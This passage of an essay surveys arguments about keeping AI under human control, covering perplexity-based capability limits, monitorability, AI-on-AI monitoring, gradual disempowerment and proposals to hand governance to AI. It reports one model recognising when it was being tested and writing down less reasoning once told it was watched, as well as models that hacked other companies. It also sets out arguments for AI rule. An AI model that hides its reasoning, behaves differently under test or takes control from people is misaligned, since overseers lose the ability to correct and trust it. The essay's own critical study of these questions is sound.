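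### Control under competitive pressure

Aguirre also argues that companies and governments are unlikely to build strong controls while they race one another, face pressure to hand more work to machines, and risk systems spreading by themselves. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

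*Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI in August 2025, takes a more hopeful view of AI agents. It argues that organisations already hire people whose goals differ from their own and have many ways to supervise them. They could let agents do routine work while people make the strategic decisions. The author admits that one kind of supervision did not work well for him. Claude Code, an agent that runs commands on a user's computer, asked for his permission before taking potentially harmful actions. He often did not understand the requests, grew tired of them and gave blanket permission for many common commands.

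He thinks better methods of supervision can solve this problem, and he may be right for agents about as capable as people. A manager can supervise an accountant partly because another accountant can check the books, but no human could check a superintelligence's work in that way.

Competition makes control harder but not impossible, since people could change the conditions in which they build AI. Aguirre thinks developers might in theory keep control by using formally verified systems, whose behaviour they have proved mathematically, and by expanding the systems' abilities gradually and with extreme care. That would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities. Without it, he says, the winner of the race would not possess superintelligence for long, if at all. In the assurance game, racing alone would then be worth very little.

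### What the halting problem rules out

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues looked for a mathematical limit on control. The paper, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given computer program will eventually finish or run for ever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every possible program and input.

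The argument about harm works by contradiction:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker. For any program and input, it always says correctly whether running that program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless calculation. Write a new program that runs the calculation and, if it ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. Ask the checker about the new program. The program is harmful if the calculation finishes and harmless if it runs for ever.
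4. The checker's answer therefore reveals whether the calculation finishes. Since this works for any calculation, the checker solves the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So there can be no perfect checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program that a general-purpose computer can, on input that might be as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that strictly containing it would require people to simulate it, and that such a simulation is infeasible in both theory and practice.

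The proof is sound, but it has little to do with superintelligence. It applies equally to ordinary programs such as word processors, which nobody considers uncontrollable. Engineers avoid the problem by checking one program at a time and writing that program in a form they can analyse. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, did what its specification required. The core had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines.

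A checker can also be useful if it sometimes returns "don't know". Turing's result does not rule out a checker that is never wrong when it labels a program safe. People could run only the programs it labels safe, though they would have to give up some safe programs that it could not judge.

None of this lets anyone verify a frontier model. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved some properties of neural networks that advised aircraft on avoiding collisions, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons. The researchers could also state the properties exactly, such as which advice a network must give when another aircraft is far away. A large language model has many billions of weights, and nobody has defined "does not harm people" precisely enough to prove it. AI may help with the work of proving things, as Claude did with the Riemann Hypothesis. People would still have to decide what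 to prove, and a proof of the wrong property could give them false confidence.

### Is total control the right standard?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, reaches a broader conclusion. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020) he argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

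- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that she probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it does not wait for an order at all, and takes her to a gym because it believes that exercise would be good for her.

Explicit control leaves the decision with the passenger but could kill her. The other kinds of control rely more and more on the car's judgement, so Yampolskiy thinks no arrangement gives people both complete control and safety. He also imagines giving an obedient machine the order "Disobey!", which it can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction.

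That paradox rules out perfect obedience, but people don't need it. An army can function even though no soldier could follow that order. The car that stops at the first safe place also meets Aguirre's conditions well enough, since the passenger can understand it, redirect it and switch it off once it has stopped.

Yampolskiy is more convincing about the burden of proof. Nobody has shown that people can control superintelligence, and he thinks those who want to build it should have to show this first. Even a tiny failure rate might be too high. If a system makes a billion decisions a day and each independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one such failure in a day is about 63 percent. People can live with such failures if they can repair the damage, but not if a single one could end their control for good.

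### Limiting how far machines get ahead

The arguments from conflict and from speed grow stronger as the machine gets further ahead of the people overseeing it. They apply much less to a machine only slightly more capable than its supervisors. So one possible policy is to build AI up to the level people can oversee and go further only when oversight has improved.

One way to keep control of such machines is to leave out a dangerous ability. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre argues that combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the highest human level, would let machines replace people completely. A program can predict the shapes of proteins far better than any biologist without being able to run a company.

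In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead propose limiting how capable the most advanced systems become overall. They want "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. They write that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Aguirre shares this view, but he thinks controlling any superintelligence is close to impossible, while they think people could control one within limits.

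They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they called on other leading developers to make the same commitment. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said that monitoring and alignment would limit progress in the near term, and that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it was comfortable letting AI become.

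### What perplexity measures

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which is the same as if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely ones. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1.

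OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure on November 22 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published scores for its models. He gives the scores as log-perplexity. The middle column below converts them to perplexity, assuming he used natural logarithms, as is usual in this field.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
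| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (still ahead) | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot predict |

Pachocki argues that a model gains most of its intelligence during pretraining, when it learns to predict vast amounts of text, and that later training brings out abilities it already has. If so, developers could use a shared pretraining score as a sign that new abilities might appear, including ones nobody had designed a test for. He proposes that companies commit to staying below a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

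A perplexity limit has an advantage over a limit on computing power. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the chips, that model can fall below a computing limit, but its perplexity score will be the same. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, made this point in comments quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

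### Does perplexity track dangerous ability?

OpenAI's own scores give reason for doubt because, as Mowshowitz notes, they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI developed its reasoning models in those years, mainly by improving what happens after pretraining. If companies had agreed in 2023 on a limit just beyond GPT-4's score, it would have allowed most of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering, greatly increases the model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

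Mowshowitz also questions whether lower perplexity caused the jump in mathematics at 0.76. OpenAI's models were improving in many ways at once, so the two could have moved together without one causing the other. Google DeepMind researchers make the more basic point in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

Perplexity is a poor measure for a limit set "relative to people". Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. By this measure, machines overtook people years ago, when they were plainly worse at most kinds of work. Perplexity can help compare one model with another, but it cannot show how much more capable a model is than the people who must control it.

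Some of any text is unpredictable, so a model's score cannot fall below a certain floor, and nobody knows where that floor is. Lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 percent of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only 13 percent if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects small improvements in the score near the floor to correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so regulators could not space the limits evenly and expect each step to be equally safe.

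Different companies' scores are also hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. A model whose errors on a text total 80 units over 100 tokens scores 0.8, while one that predicts the text equally well but divides it into 80 tokens scores 1.0. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests measuring error per byte instead, which would remove this difference.

Pachocki's scores come from a test on OpenAI's internal computer code, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify them. Microsoft has used OpenAI's test set with permission and reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, so companies can share a test, but an independent evaluator would be better placed than a business partner to check the results.

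These weaknesses make perplexity more useful as an early warning than as a boundary. A sharp fall could oblige a company to stop and test for dangerous abilities such as hacking. A steady score should not reassure anyone, because a model can become more dangerous without its perplexity falling.

### Why monitoring comes first

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Monitorability is closest to Aguirre's condition of comprehensibility, which the other conditions partly depend on.

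Rodriguez writes that two of the main methods of monitoring AI models are weakening. Safety testers found that OpenAI's Astra model detected about half the time that it was in a test. If a model recognises a test and behaves well, the result does not show how it behaves elsewhere. Developers also read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, but when the testers told Astra that somebody was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

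Whether a model made a mistake or deliberately broke a rule can depend on what it believed. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* describes an Anthropic model that hacked another company while wrongly believing it was in a simulation. OpenAI's agents, the article says, knew what they were doing. Both did real damage, but developers would need a different remedy for each, and they can only choose the right one if they can find out what the model believed.

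A monitoring requirement would therefore address a real weakness if it set a standard that a company could fail. Pachocki gives one possible milestone, developing a successor to the monitors that read chains of thought. He, Altman and Brockman do not say how often the successor would have to catch misconduct or who would test it.

### Using AI to watch AI

No team of people could review everything that thousands of fast agents do, so oversight on that scale would need AI. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI, thinks trusted systems must help people watch and restrain other systems. The trusted systems would provide the speed that Aguirre's slow executive lacks, and people would set the rules and investigate the cases those systems flagged.

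Barak writes in his blog post *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Windows on Theory, 2025) that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". He expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so he doubts that a method with no sign of working today will work later. Researchers can therefore test his proposal on existing models.

Extra monitors help most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three monitors misses one dangerous action in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will miss only one in a thousand. If they are copies of the same model, they may all miss the same one in ten, in which case adding more copies will not help. A monitor could also share the aims of the system it watches. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei calls AI an incredibly valuable tool for alignment research but warns that people may be unable to trust its work.

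Barak's approach is more plausible for small steps in capability than for large ones. People can test a monitor slightly more capable than themselves by planting misconduct and checking whether the monitor reports it. They could then use that monitor to help check a somewhat stronger one. Each step adds some error, though, and if progress is fast, developers may take the next step before they have finished checking the last.

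### Who would set the limit, and who would obey it?

OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but does not say how. InfoCom notes that the proposal does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might play. In September, when Amodei and Altman first called for a slower pace, Aiden Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, asked whether a few dominant Silicon Valley companies should write safety standards for the whole world. The same question applies to a limit based on a measure OpenAI chose and a test set it owns.

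OpenAI gave a clearer answer three years earlier in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It suggested that developers might agree to limit how much the capability of the most advanced AI could grow each year. It also expected that the world would eventually need an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict their use. The 2026 proposal includes a more detailed measure but does not provide for an inspector.

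Altman argues that the companies that signed the White House accord in September have already agreed to develop shared safety standards, and that these could include perplexity. But the accord is voluntary, and Amodei says the companies would need at least a waiver from competition law to adopt a common limit, because a court might treat a joint slowdown as collusion. Congress could remove that legal risk and make the limit compulsory.

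So far Microsoft has followed OpenAI in publishing a score. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish theirs too, but he thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so before December 14, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends. Publication is a useful start, since companies cannot keep to a common limit without knowing their scores. But it does not commit them to stopping, and Pachocki has not proposed a number for the first limit or a date for adopting it. An American agreement would also leave Chinese developers free to continue.

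In 1993, Vinge thought that rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would prefer the unrestrained version. Developers who expect to keep control may well think that limiting their machines would give rivals an advantage.

### A date or a condition

Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He also expects AI to speed up work on alignment and monitoring, but probably not enough to keep pace with those advances.

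Christiano fears that the gap could open even sooner. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Christiano wants developers to slow down now and concentrate on security and alignment. He argues that a delay would be more dangerous once the machines are more powerful, because somebody could steal the systems, or the methods for building them, while their makers held them back.

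Suppose that adequate monitoring would take six years to develop, starting at the end of 2026. A company that regards superintelligence in 2028 as inevitable would have to run it after two years of that research, while a company that waited for adequate monitoring would not run it until 2032. If Aguirre is right that no realistic amount of research would be enough, the company that waited would never build the machine. OpenAI says it would prefer that to losing control.

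## Could control pass to machines without anyone deciding it?

Even if there were a limit on how capable machines could become, people could keep giving them more work. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, decide where to invest and run the factories, all better than people at rival companies, even those who use AI. If human involvement only slows such a company down, he writes in *The Silent Consensus*, its managers and owners have a strong reason to give up control. If this happened throughout the economy, people would lose their leading role in commerce without any machine rebelling or anyone choosing that result.

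OpenAI published the essay in November 2026 as Ball's own view. He does not claim to know what would come next. Machines that cared about people might share their wealth with them, a few people might end up with extraordinary power, or everyone might matter less and less.

Ball calls this a silent consensus because he thinks many people in the AI industry expect something like it but seldom say so. He had presented the idea in a lecture at Harvard on October 22. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that insiders agree because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. This is one insider's impression of his colleagues, though it matches what Teslo reported. Ball rejects the consensus, mainly on moral grounds.

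His example holds only if people do nothing but slow the business down, and he gives no date for it. A company gains something by keeping its staff if they catch expensive mistakes or if its customers prefer to deal with a person.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to culture and government. They think institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Citizens and workers influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or boycott, but also just by being needed. The influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because every society has had it. If AI replaces people's work, that influence disappears. Their open influence also weakens, since a strike achieves little when machines can do the strikers' jobs.

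Someone can buy a cup of coffee because she earns wages, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because they earn wages too. For over a century, about 60 percent of American national income has gone to labour. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave them fewer jobs to move to. Without wages or some replacement income, people could buy less, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

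Expecting automation can also speed it up. Students who think AI will soon read medical scans may decide against training as radiologists. Hospitals then have fewer radiologists to hire and more reason to buy the AI.

Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out. AI systems can now write and recommend material themselves, which weakens that check. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. It did little harm, but it spread without anyone planning it. Users posted its conversations online, and these became part of the data that companies used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then make even another company's model behave like Sydney.

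Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers who wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and police officers could refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that if automated forces keep order and data centres supply the revenue, a government may no longer need the cooperation of its people.

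States that live on oil money are a partial test of what happens when governments depend less on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that such governments can ignore their citizens more easily. But Norway was a democracy long before its first big oil discovery in 1969, and it still is. Strong institutions may survive a new source of revenue if they are in place first, though Norway also still taxes its citizens heavily.

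A problem in one area can spread to the others. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even a sensible remedy may move the problem elsewhere. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they now rely on the government for money, and it no longer needs their taxes.

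In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state behaves. In the more severe one, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Both outcomes could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so making each system well aligned would not be enough to prevent them. The researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

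The milder outcome is easier to believe. Democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work, partly because they vote. Open influence such as voting can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, although other people's work still funds much of the spending on retired people. For the severe outcome to happen, voters would also have to lose the power to defend their incomes while they were still rich enough to notice.

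### Losing the skill to take over again

People may also lose the ability to do the work they have handed over to machines. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV that a slow loss of control is already under way. In his account, an office worker teaches an AI system to do his job, others do the same at every level, and eventually the company lets them go and the AI runs the business. Meanwhile, people do less mental work, so their abilities decline and they rely on the machines more. Russell calls this a vicious cycle that leads in only one direction.

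Some evidence supports the first step of that cycle. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before its introduction and 22 percent afterwards. The patients differed between the two periods, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall.

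A reversible decision to hand a task to machines can become permanent if people lose the skill to do it themselves, as with the electricity grid that nobody could run without its AI. Butler joked about this kind of dependence, and Kaczynski predicted it.

But the decline is not inevitable. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often because heavy use of autopilot could erode their skills. Practice costs money, and a regulator can make every airline pay for it. Without such a requirement, a company with less careful rivals may decide it can't afford to train people for work they no longer do.

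### How fast would people lose ground?

The speed of the drift depends on how much human involvement slows growth. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One leaves nearly all its decisions to AI and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 7 percent. After 20 years the first is 6.7 times its original size and the second is 3.9 times. The AI-run firm then makes up about 63 percent of their combined size. If it grew by 30 percent a year instead, it would make up about 98 percent.

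In general, if the AI-run firm grows at rate *a* and the other at rate *h*, the AI-run firm's share after *t* years is

1 / (1 + ((1 + h)/(1 + a))^t).

With *h* fixed at 7 percent, the formula gives these results:

| Annual growth of the AI-run firm | Its share after 10 years | Its share after 20 years | Years until its share is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 63% | 79 |
| 15% | 67% | 81% | 30 |
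| 30% | 88% | 98% | 11 |

A society would have decades to notice what was happening and change its rules if the growth rates differed by three points, but only about one decade if they differed by 23. In every row, the firm that keeps people in charge nearly quadruples in 20 years, so its owners and staff might feel they were doing well while they lost influence over the economy.

Human involvement is much less practical for some decisions than for others. If a board takes a day to approve a factory that takes two years to build, it delays the factory by about 0.1 percent. If a person must spend one minute approving each of 10,000 payments a day, the company needs about 21 full-time staff just to approve them. We should therefore expect companies to hand over small, frequent decisions to AI first. They could keep making the large, rare ones themselves with little delay. But a board that chooses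 between three plans has limited power if AI wrote all three and the board cannot judge what the AI left out.

Human supervision would also slow firms down more as machines got faster. A day's wait for a signature adds little to a step that takes a team a month, but it makes a step that takes AI systems an hour many times longer. The slow chief executive in Aguirre's comparison has the same problem. So supervision that barely slows a firm this year may slow it considerably later, even if the supervisors work just as they did before.

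### How much have AI companies handed over?

AI companies are among the heaviest users of their own products, so any drift of control to machines should show there early. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, the company disclosed in its stock market filing, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Since April, Anthropic's monthly use of Claude, valued at the prices it charges customers, has exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares.

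These figures have important limits. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of the code was used without human changes. Anthropic also acknowledged that outsiders had not verified several of its operating figures. Since it sells Claude to programmers, a high number helps advertise the product. The company grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September, so it has not been replacing its staff overall.

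Writing code is also different from deciding what to build, and Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work. But if an engineer produced 45 times as much code as before and spent no more time reviewing it, code that once would have had an hour of review would get 80 seconds. Claude also does some of the reviewing. The loss of oversight may be smaller than this suggests, because the volume of code is a poor guide to how much of it matters, but the company could still lose a good deal of oversight without ever deciding to.

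METR, an outside organization, estimates that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as before. It considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The estimate could be too high because it comes from tasks that are easy to check and because earlier progress may have been unusually slow. METR noted in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted was open to several interpretations.

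In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work as much as 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. For example, if AI made half of a company's work 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the company would be only 1.8 times faster, and the unchanged half would take up 92 percent of the time. If people did that half, managers who wanted to go faster would have a strong reason to hand it to AI next.

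That point may be closer than most people expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) relied on METR's estimate, which METR called very uncertain, to revise their forecasts. They now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI, provided nobody deliberately slows progress. As recently as August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

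Even if they are right, such a company would not yet be the one Ball describes. AI alone could outperform people alone, while the two together still outperformed either. Managers would lose their commercial reason to keep people in research only if adding them to the AI made the results worse or slower.

Companies might still have a safety reason to keep people involved. Dario Amodei wrote on November 25 that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. He did not say where the limit on autonomy should be. Without a limit, a company could reach fully autonomous development through many small reductions in supervision.

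Better measurements would make such steps easier to see. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. The share of code Claude writes measures neither. Tracking what AI could take over next is also getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reviewed public models for METR and concluded, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming more difficult to measure.

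Outside the AI companies, AI has displaced workers more slowly than many people predicted. Ball told his Harvard audience that if believers in the silent consensus had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would probably have expected far more unemployment than there is. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that people should set clear boundaries on what they hand over. He allows that recursive self-improvement might change this. The evidence so far supports both men about the speed of change, but a slow start doesn't show that people will keep control of the important decisions.

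### Could owners or courts stop it?

The people who own a company can order its managers to keep humans in charge, even if that lowers profits. Anthropic's seven co-founders are in a strong position to do this because by majority vote they direct a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on key matters, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. On those matters, other shareholders could not outvote them to stop the company from slowing down or to make it slow down.

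Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may keep collecting profits after they stop directing the business, because AI systems will do too much, too fast, for anyone to follow. An owner who insists on supervision will also grow the business more slowly than rivals who don't. Ownership doesn't protect people without shares, such as a bookkeeper who loses her influence when her employer stops needing her, even if the owners keep theirs. Sam Altman has said that AI is shifting the balance between capital and labour and that he doesn't think anyone knows what to do about it, according to Futurism's *Sam Altman Admits That AI Is Disrupting the Basic Fabric of Capitalism*.

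A law could restrict every owner at once. Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are incorporated, already requires company directors to be human. If a new law also reserved certain decisions for people, both firms in the example would grow at 7 percent and neither would gain on the other. The law would not apply to foreign competitors, but a country that gave up three percentage points of growth would fall behind slowly enough to have time to reconsider.

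It is harder to write a law that keeps the human role from becoming a formality. A director can approve whatever the AI recommends without understanding it, and a law cannot easily prevent that. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help draft and interpret laws, which could make the laws too complex for most people to follow without AI.

Some remedies would leave control with very few people. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a critical account of Ball's lecture, reports that he preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation because strict rules might drive dangerous development underground. It says he was also open to restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalizing the industry. The Salient objects that a handful of companies would then have a monopoly. People who fear control by machines could therefore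 disagree sharply about such a plan with people who fear control by a few companies.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, could make supervision worth its cost. Suppose the AI-run firm grows by 10 percent a year, but its mistakes cause other people yearly losses equal to 4 percent of its size. If it pays nothing, it outgrows the supervised firm. If courts make it pay in full, its growth falls to about 6 percent and the supervised firm grows faster. But if the AI-run firm grew by 30 percent, the same payments would still leave it growing by 26 percent, so liability would slow the drift toward machine control without stopping it.

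Courts also need a defendant and a harm they can trace to it. They can make a bank pay for wrongly refusing a loan, but they would struggle to hold any one company liable for its small part in a general loss of human influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many actors, with no single defining event. Liability therefore suits accidents in an automated economy better than it suits gradual loss of control.

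### Would voters allow it?

Voters could demand all these measures, and most Americans already say they want AI kept under human control. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections might matter less, even if they continue. Politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. And a government that needed little from its citizens could ignore them with little risk.

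Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios treat society as too passive. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political movements and people's resistance to losing their freedom. He expects major conflict well before machines run everything, and thinks that merely expecting very powerful AI could cause upheaval. The trajectory might then change direction or even reverse.

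Jedlička is right that people push back, as Americans' growing opposition to new data centres shows. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Resistance makes a smooth transfer of control to machines less likely, but we still don't know who would win the conflict.

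Much depends on when voters act, because the reply that governments will not need their citizens applies to a late stage, when machines already supply most of a government's revenue and much of its force. The United States is far from that stage, since income and payroll taxes on individuals and their employers still bring in more than 80 percent of federal revenue.

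## Should people hand over control willingly?

People could lose control to machines through competition even if they want to keep it. Some people who work on AI think humanity should give it up willingly once machines can govern better than humans. The blogger Scott Alexander finds this plausible and defends it in *Against Against Handover*. He distinguishes it from successionism, the belief that AI should take over even if humans die or lose what they care about. He describes supporters of handover as putting human interests first and thinking that aligned AI in power might serve those interests well.

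Nobody has properly measured how common this view is. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) cites Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, and that support is even higher inside the AI companies. This is her impression, and she mentions in *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) that she had moved to San Francisco only three weeks earlier. But she is convinced that the people she met believe what they say and are not just promoting their products.

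### Machines that decide better

About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If machines drove every car and caused a tenth as many deaths, each year of delay in switching to them would mean about 36,000 avoidable deaths. In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that supporters of handing over control expect the same reasoning to apply elsewhere. They say that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, keeping people in charge becomes irrational or even unethical.

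Alexander extends the argument to government. He sees the state as a provider of services, such as public order and redistribution, that help people pursue their own goals. He argues that if robots collect rubbish more safely than people, a city should let them, and that if they could also legislate better, people should let them do that too. He thinks people resist the idea because they believe leadership means having one of their own in charge.

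The comparison with driving is weaker than it looks. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and anyone can count them, so statisticians can show that one driver is safer than another. But legislators mostly choose between things that people want to different degrees, such as spending a billion dollars on cancer care or on nurseries, and no safety record shows which is better. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, goes further. He regards every person and every society as a coalition of competing wills, so there is no single will for a machine to serve. Losers in a democracy can win the next election, but any permanent settlement would create permanent losers, and he thinks they would be right to reject it.

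Alexander could answer that AI might find compromises that human politicians miss. But a parliament could ask AI for such compromises and then vote on them, so people would get much of the benefit without giving up the vote.

### If nobody can stop superintelligence

Some people argue for handover without wanting it. Teslo quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big companies. Permanent rule by AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other once superintelligence existed, and he thought nobody could stop it now. He still preferred a benevolent AI ruler to his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

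If somebody will build superintelligence and nobody can control it, his conclusion is hard to avoid, because people can only hope for a good ruler instead of a bad one. But whether somebody builds it depends partly on what people like him do next. If the race is an assurance game, in which each builder would stop if confident that the others would too, a builder who says the race can't be stopped makes it harder to stop. Teslo says he sounded resigned, which is acceptance of handover only in the weakest sense.

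Alexander also gives a reason to fear human control. If AI replaced the workers and soldiers whose cooperation rulers now need, a president with a robot army could seize power and keep it for ever, so the defenders of freedom would have to defeat every attempt. Alexander therefore discusses five ways to put AI in positions of control. He calls the mildest "Kemalist AI", after the Turkish army officers who saw themselves as guardians of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. Those officers also removed elected governments several times, which shows the danger of guardians whom voters cannot dismiss. At the other extreme, people would ask a godlike AI that they had judged to be fully aligned to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version.

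A simple calculation shows both the strength and the weakness of his point about tyrants. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that somebody seizes permanent power, freedom has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 percent chance of lasting five centuries. But if people halved the yearly risk every ten years, with better laws and better checks on whoever commands the machines, freedom would have about an 82 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. Handing power to an AI would then be safer only if people could be more than 82 percent sure that it was benevolent and would stay so. Teslo doubts anyone could ever establish this.

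### Machines as heirs

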